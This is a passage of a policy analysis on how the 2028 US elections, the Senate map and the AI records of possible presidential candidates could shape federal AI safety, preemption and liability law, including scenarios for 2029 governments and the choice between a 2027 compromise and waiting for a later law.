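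Even strict liability can't make a developer pay more than it is worth. If a developer worth $50 billion causes $1 trillion in damage, it goes bankrupt and victims lose most of what they are owed. The developer therefore has little financial reason to prevent damage beyond what it could pay for, so safety advocates would probably still want testing and audits.

The Hawley and Murphy bill has the better chance of passing in the next Congress. It addresses a recent and visible problem, requires only reasonable limits on hacking, and could be included with cybersecurity measures in a defense bill. Its sponsors would probably have to drop or narrow the criminal penalties for developers, because few senators in either party will want to imprison an executive who merely should have known what an agent could do.

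## What could the 2028 elections change?

The 2028 elections could remove the biggest obstacle to a strict AI law, a Republican president's veto. They are much less likely to give Republicans control of Congress. Democrats will enter the campaign with so many seats that a Republican president would probably have to negotiate with a Democratic majority in at least one chamber.

### The seats on the ballot

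On November 7, 2028, Americans will elect a president, all 435 House members and 34 senators. Democrats hold 16 of those Senate seats and Republicans hold 18. *The 10 Senate Seats Most Likely to Flip in 2028* (Cillizza, 2026) gives 19 and 16, but these total 35 instead of 34, and *Room for Expansion* (Kerbel, 2026) names only 16 Democratic seats.

In 2024, Trump won five of the Democratic-held states: Arizona, Georgia, Nevada, Ohio and Pennsylvania. Kamala Harris won none of the Republican-held ones. Republicans have only 44 seats, so they would have 49 if they won all five states and lost none of their own. To control the Senate, they would also have to win at least one state that Harris carried, or at least two if a Democrat became vice president and could break ties.

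Republicans also see the 2028 Senate map as difficult. Political Wire's *Republican Lawmakers See ‘Brutal’ Senate Map in 2028* (2026) quotes a Fox News report that it may be "insurmountable" for them. In *The New Shape of the Senate*, Kondik (2026) thinks they may need several elections to regain the majority and probably have to win back Arizona or Georgia first. Kerbel already counts Arizona as safe for Democrats.

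Democrats need a net gain of four seats to reach 60. *GOP senate seats most at risk in 2028 after Democrats' blue wave* (Skinner, 2026) reports that political scientists consider Chuck Grassley of Iowa, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and Ted Budd of North Carolina the most vulnerable Republicans. Several of the political scientists also named Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, Jerry Moran of Kansas and Ashley Moody of Florida. *How Dems could expand their Senate majority in '28* (Nir, 2026) even discusses Utah. Cillizza says that reaching 60 would be far from easy. He is probably right, because Democrats would have to repeat wins in conservative states without the advantage of a midterm under an unpopular president.

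Flipping some of these seats would do little to help an AI bill pass. Moran has sponsored federal review of frontier models, so replacing him with a Democrat might only swap one yes vote for another. Beating a Republican who opposes all federal AI rules would add a vote.

In the House, Republicans need to gain 43 to 45 seats, depending on the Louisiana runoffs. No party has gained that many in a presidential election year since 1948. Kondik counts 59 Democratic seats in districts that Trump won, and Republicans would have to take about three-quarters of them. They will also have fewer chances to redraw districts in their favor. *How every state could draw a new House map for 2028* (Wolf, 2026) reports that Democratic wins ended Republicans' power to pass new maps in seven states, including Texas, Georgia and North Carolina, although the national map still favors Republicans.

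The presidency is much more open. Republicans won landslides in the 1994 and 2010 midterms, and Democratic presidents won reelection two years later.

### The Republicans who might run

No major-party candidate had formally declared by October 7, according to 2028 Tracker's *2028 Presidential Candidates*, which calls Vice President JD Vance the early Republican front-runner. James Fishback, an investor who lost a race for Florida governor, announced a run on October 27 (News Facts Network, *James Fishback Announces 2028 White House Run After Failed Florida Governor Campaign*, 2026). Nikki Haley, who challenged Trump in 2024, ruled out a run on November 12 (Boggs, *Nikki Haley rules out 2028 run, warns Republicans to ‘hear the signs’*, 2026).

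**JD Vance** distrusts both AI regulation and the companies asking for it. In Paris in February 2025, he told other governments that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He also warned that large companies may ask for safety rules for their own benefit. In May 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

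Vance has kept to this position. On September 14, 2026, after AI executives had called for government oversight, he said their request felt like a "Trojan horse" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Where the candidates stand on AI*). He worries that heavy rules would shut out smaller competitors. He could be harder to persuade than Trump, because a joint appeal from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would confirm his suspicion. A law that exempted small developers, as much of the FRONTIER Act does, would at least address his stated objection.

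**Ted Cruz** said "I want to be president" in August 2026 and has resisted the idea that the party should nominate Vance without a contest (Hallas, 2026, *Cruz says 'I want to be president' after spurning Vance consensus*). He has the clearest pro-industry record of the likely Republican candidates. He led the 2025 push for a moratorium on state AI laws, though in September 2026 he negotiated over a bill on catastrophic risks.

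**Ron DeSantis** is likely to run, according to 2028 Tracker. In November 2025, he came out against a federal ban on state AI laws. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) describes him as one of the loudest Republican voices for state regulation. His AI record deals much more with children and data centers than with frontier models.

**Josh Hawley** is a less certain candidate. *28 for '28* (Mark, 2026), a July survey of possible candidates, includes him. Hawley introduced testing and liability bills in September 2025 and called for a data center moratorium in November 2026. His presidency would change AI law more than any other Republican victory, but he would first have to beat the sitting vice president in a primary.

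Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, also appears on most lists of possible candidates. He told *Vanity Fair* in December 2025 that he would be among the first to support Vance if Vance ran.

### The Democrats who might run

**Gavin Newsom**, whose term as governor of California ends in January 2027, has the longest record of signing and vetoing AI bills. In September 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, writing that it could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. In October 2025 he signed safety rules for companion chatbots but vetoed a stricter bill, because he thought it might keep minors from using chatbots at all.

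Newsom went further on September 9, 2026, when he signed two bills on independent assessments and audits of AI models. He also called on the federal government to act (Beeton, 2026, *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers*). Newsom seems willing to regulate frontier developers, but has preferred duties they can accept. He would probably sign something like the FRONTIER Act. It is much less clear whether he would sign a strict liability bill.

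**Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez** would probably be the strictest of the leading Democrats on AI. At a House hearing in November 2025, she warned that an AI bubble could threaten the economy and opposed bailing out AI companies. In March 2026, she and Bernie Sanders proposed a bill for a data center moratorium. She also has a bill on deepfakes. Her record is stronger on corporate power and victims' rights than on testing models.

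**Pete Buttigieg**, the former transportation secretary, said on September 13, 2026, that AI "of course" poses a threat to humanity. He called for federal regulation like that of nuclear energy and aviation. Regulators in both fields approve designs before anyone uses them, so the comparison suggests that AI systems would need approval before release, though he did not specify the details.

**Kamala Harris**, then vice president, argued in a November 2023 speech in London that governments should address AI's present harms, such as biased algorithms, as well as catastrophic ones. She called AI companies' voluntary commitments a first step and said legislation should follow.

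**Josh Shapiro**, the governor of Pennsylvania, has been friendlier to data center construction. He welcomed a $20 billion Amazon investment in June 2025. In February 2026 he proposed that developers supply their own power or pay its full cost.

Other possible candidates took positions after September 8, 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that staff there and at OpenAI believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois called for immediate action from the industry and Washington. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut wanted a system that would let research continue safely. Representative Ro Khanna of California made the most specific proposal that week, a licensing system with a federal agency and criminal penalties for releasing models without certification.

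### Could the primaries make AI a presidential issue?

In August 2026 most of these Democrats were avoiding the subject of a pause. Otterbein and Thompson (2026) reported in *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development* that some party strategists feared being caught unprepared. Coxon resigned two weeks later, and his post reached a huge audience. Within a day at least 22 elected officials, all but three of them Democrats, had replied to him with calls for regulation. No poll or bill had changed in that time, but the post was enough to make silence look risky.

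Primaries reward this kind of quick response. When a dozen candidates agree on most issues, each needs a way to stand out, and their party doesn't yet have a standard position on AI. If Khanna or Ocasio-Cortez promises to require licenses for frontier models, reporters will ask the others whether they would do the same. Groups that care about AI can also send questionnaires, offer endorsements and spend money.

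Mentions of technology by 21 potential Democratic contenders nearly quadrupled on X and nearly tripled in press releases from January 1 to October 15, 2026, according to an analysis described by Mills and Curi. Reset Tech, which campaigns for technology regulation, commissioned the analysis. Technology became the second most common topic in the releases, after jobs and the economy. But the mentions clustered around data centers and phone bans in schools, so candidates could talk about technology often without making any commitment on frontier models.

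The 2008 Democratic primary shows how a campaign promise can become law. John Edwards published a plan for universal health insurance in February 2007, and Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton published theirs later that year. Obama signed the Affordable Care Act as president in March 2010. The law required adults to buy insurance, which he had opposed as a candidate, so his promise put health insurance on the agenda but did not settle the law's terms. Senate Democrats also had 60 votes, enough to overcome a filibuster, when they passed their version.

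AI could divide Republicans more sharply. Vance can't easily separate himself from the administration he serves in, and Stokel-Walker notes his reported role in returning Jensen Huang to Nvidia. DeSantis or Hawley could attack him for that and for the White House's campaign against state AI laws. But Trump's support may matter more to Republican voters, and if Vance wins easily, the party will have little reason to argue about AI.

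### Five governments that could take office in 2029

The table assumes that Congress has not passed a frontier safety law by then and that the filibuster survives. Its entries are inferred from the candidates' records, the seat counts and the bills of 2025 and 2026, not taken from published forecasts.

| Government in January 2029 | Frontier safety | Preemption | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Democratic | Audits and compulsory testing likely; approval before release possible | A narrow ceiling at most | A new right to sue possible; strict liability unlikely |
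| Democratic president, divided Congress | Audits and incident reports possible | A narrow ceiling, as the price of a safety law | Mostly deadlock |
| Unified Republican, president close to the industry | Disclosure or voluntary testing | A broad ceiling attempted, probably blocked | A liability shield attempted, probably blocked |
| Unified Republican, populist president | Compulsory testing possible | Broad ceiling unlikely | Liability for reckless design possible |
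| Republican president, at least one Democratic chamber | Audits and incident reports possible | A narrow ceiling at most | Narrow rules on AI agents possible |

**A unified Democratic government** would still need 60 Senate votes for most AI laws. If Democrats kept 56 seats, they would need four Republicans, as they do now. But a Democratic president would sign what those 60 senators accept, so the party would no longer have to choose between satisfying Trump and finding the 67 Senate votes needed to override his veto. Hawley would support compulsory testing, as would Moran if he is still in the Senate. Approval before release would be harder to pass, because few other Republicans have shown interest in it.

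If one party won the White House and both chambers of Congress in 2028, it could pass a reconciliation bill with only 50 senators and the vice president. But reconciliation covers only taxes and spending, so it couldn't be used to require testing or set liability rules. A bill like the AI LEAD Act would have its best chance under Democratic committee chairs and a supportive president, but it would still need votes from Republicans who dislike lawsuits.

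**A Democratic president with a divided Congress** would have to bargain with a Republican speaker or majority leader who could keep bills off the floor. Republicans would want limits on state laws, and the president would want duties for developers. That points to a law like the FRONTIER Act, with preemption limited to catastrophic risk. Expanding lawsuits would be very hard, because a Republican chamber would not have to vote on it. This government is less likely than it sounds, because Republicans would have to gain seven Senate seats or more than 40 House seats in an election that their presidential candidate lost.

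**A unified Republican government under a president close to the industry** would try again to override state AI laws. With 50 senators and the vice president, Republicans would need ten Democrats to end a filibuster, and those Democrats would ask for federal safety requirements in return. They would also block a broad liability shield. As president, Cruz would be closer to the industry than Vance, who might support a national standard but object to one that OpenAI or Google had helped write.

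Republicans could try reconciliation again, but they would have to keep the support of their own populists, which they failed to do in 2025 with 53 Senate seats.

**A unified Republican government under a populist** could find 60 Senate votes for testing fairly easily, since most Democrats would support it. Getting the bill to the floor would be harder, because Republican leaders and committee chairs might side with the industry. But presidents can change their parties' positions. Most Republicans in Congress favored free trade before Trump took over the party, and few of them fought his tariffs. A President Hawley could shift the party on AI liability in the same way. A President DeSantis would more predictably protect state authority than back federal testing, about which he has said little.

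**A Republican president facing a Democratic chamber** is the most likely result if Republicans win the White House. Bargaining would resemble that of 2027 and 2028, with 60 Senate votes needed to pass a bill and 67 to override a veto. Democrats would block broad preemption, and the president could block strict safety rules. The outcome would depend on the president more than in any other row. Hawley might sign bills on mandatory testing and liability, while Vance might reject even audits because he sees them as favoring large companies.

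A new president could also change AI policy without Congress. A Democratic president could revoke the December 2025 order against state AI laws on the first day and disband the task force that challenges those laws in court. The new president's commerce secretary would inherit the export control powers that the government used against Anthropic in June 2026. If Congress passes a safety law in 2027, the secretary would probably decide how strictly to enforce it.

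### Should Democrats settle in 2027 or wait?

Democrats have a reason to wait, because a Democratic president would sign a stricter law. The same prospect gives companies a reason to settle early, which is partly why Hashim expects them to soften their opposition.

The invented scale from the pivotal politics model runs from 0, for no federal duties, to 10, for a license for every frontier model. In that example, Democrats could get a bill at 4 in 2027 by overriding Trump's veto. If they waited for a Democratic president in 2029, they would need only the 60th senator, who prefers 3 but would accept anything up to 6.

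But Democrats can't accept a law at 4 now and raise it to 6 later, because once the law is at 4, the 60th senator already thinks it is too strict and will refuse to go further. A compromise in 2027 would therefore make a stricter law harder to pass in 2029. The compromise would also be hard to weaken, since 41 Democratic senators could filibuster a repeal.

Suppose the bill is worth 4 to Democrats, while waiting gets them 6 if they win everything in 2028 and nothing if they don't. Waiting is worth more only if they think their chance of winning is above two-thirds, and few politicians should be that confident two years before an election.

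The comparison changes if Democrats expect to keep Congress even when a Republican wins the presidency, which the Senate map makes quite plausible. They might then get the bill at 4 in 2029 anyway, and waiting would only delay it by two years. The strongest reason to settle early is then the danger during those two years, not the risk of losing the election. Someone who shares Coxon's fears should take the weaker law, but waiting is reasonable for anyone who thinks dangerous models are ten years away.

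Senators could learn of problems from incident reports and audits under a 2027 law, and the 60th senator might then want stricter rules. But weak first laws can last a long time. Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976 and did not substantially strengthen it until 2016, even though regulators had failed to ban most uses of asbestos under it.

An expiry date would reduce this risk. If a 2027 law expired in 2031, Congress would have to negotiate again, and 41 senators could no longer preserve the old terms just by blocking a new bill. Companies would probably resist an expiry date for the limits on states, since those limits would be their reason for supporting the law. Democrats could offer to let both parts expire together.

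The companies' position on preemption should also weaken after Trump leaves. Democrats would offer a federal ceiling on state rules in 2027 mainly because Trump may demand one for his signature. A Democratic president would not demand one, and a unified Republican government is unlikely in 2029. A company that wants a national rule may therefore get its best offer in the next two years. By the same reasoning, trial lawyers and parents' groups have reason to delay legislation on liability, because they can keep suing under state law while they wait for a friendlier president.

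Republican senators Moran, Moody and Todd Young of Indiana are up for election in 2028, and a vote for modest testing would give them something to show worried voters. Hawley and Mike Rounds, also Republicans, are not up for election that year. Skinner suggests that vulnerable Republicans may distance themselves from unpopular national policies. But those who face a primary challenge first may decide that crossing Trump is the greater risk.

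Senator Hickenlooper's office wants Democrats to have results to show by 2028, but a senator competing in the presidential primary could lose votes by supporting a compromise that Trump signs. Murphy, Mark Kelly and other possible candidates would have to vote on it, and Ocasio-Cortez could call it a gift to the industry. The first primaries are likely in early 2028, so a deal would be easier to reach in 2027, before candidates start attacking each other's votes.

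Amy Klobuchar, who worked on a safety draft with John Thune and Ted Cruz, will also leave the Senate because she was elected governor of Minnesota. Cillizza reports that she will appoint her replacement before January 4 and that voters will fill the seat in a special election in 2027.

### What would upset the table?

Ending the filibuster would matter much more in 2029 than in 2027, because a Democratic president would sign what a simple majority passed. The deciding votes would come from moderate Democrats. Kondik notes that seven Democratic senators will represent states that Trump won by double digits. If all seven opposed an AI bill, a caucus of 56 would have 49 votes, one short of the 50 needed for a Democratic vice president to break the tie. A bill requiring licensing or imposing strict liability could fail that way. Only one of the seven, Sherrod Brown of Ohio, is up for election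 in 2028, so the other six should still be in office in 2029.

A Republican majority could use the same change to pass broad preemption, but only if it kept nearly all its senators together.

A serious AI incident could move an approval law or strict liability from unlikely to possible under almost any government. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in about six weeks. Members had little time to study it, but they put expiry dates on several of its surveillance powers. When one of those powers lapsed in 2015, Congress replaced it with a law that ended the government's bulk collection of phone records. An AI disaster could produce a similarly hurried law, which might give the president broad emergency powers and do little about testing or compensation, especially if the disaster was a foreign attack.

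Public concern about AI is already high and could also change the prospects for federal legislation. In an AP-NORC poll from September 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly less than half said the same about competing with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. These priorities are awkward for Vance, whose main argument against regulation is competition with China.

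Democrats don't have a clear advantage on AI, however. Two-thirds of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI in the same poll, but few thought either party had an advantage. Mills and Curi report that a YouGov poll that month found likely voters trusted Democrats more. Both findings can be true if many people prefer Democrats on AI only slightly. A Republican candidate with a credible safety plan could still compete for these voters.

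Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has called AI the "number-one issue" of 2028 (Lehane, 2026, *Special Edition*). But his company wants to shape the debate, and almost no voters named AI as their top issue in 2026. Hashim and colleagues are more cautious and say only that they can't rule out 2028 being the AI election, because the technology's economic effects will be easier to see by then.

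If voters do come to care more about AI, their particular worries will affect which policies candidates support and how easily those policies could pass. Mass layoffs would push candidates toward taxes, retraining and limits on automation, much of which could pass through reconciliation. Fear of losing control of AI would push candidates toward testing and licensing, and Democrats would still need Republican votes in the Senate to pass those.
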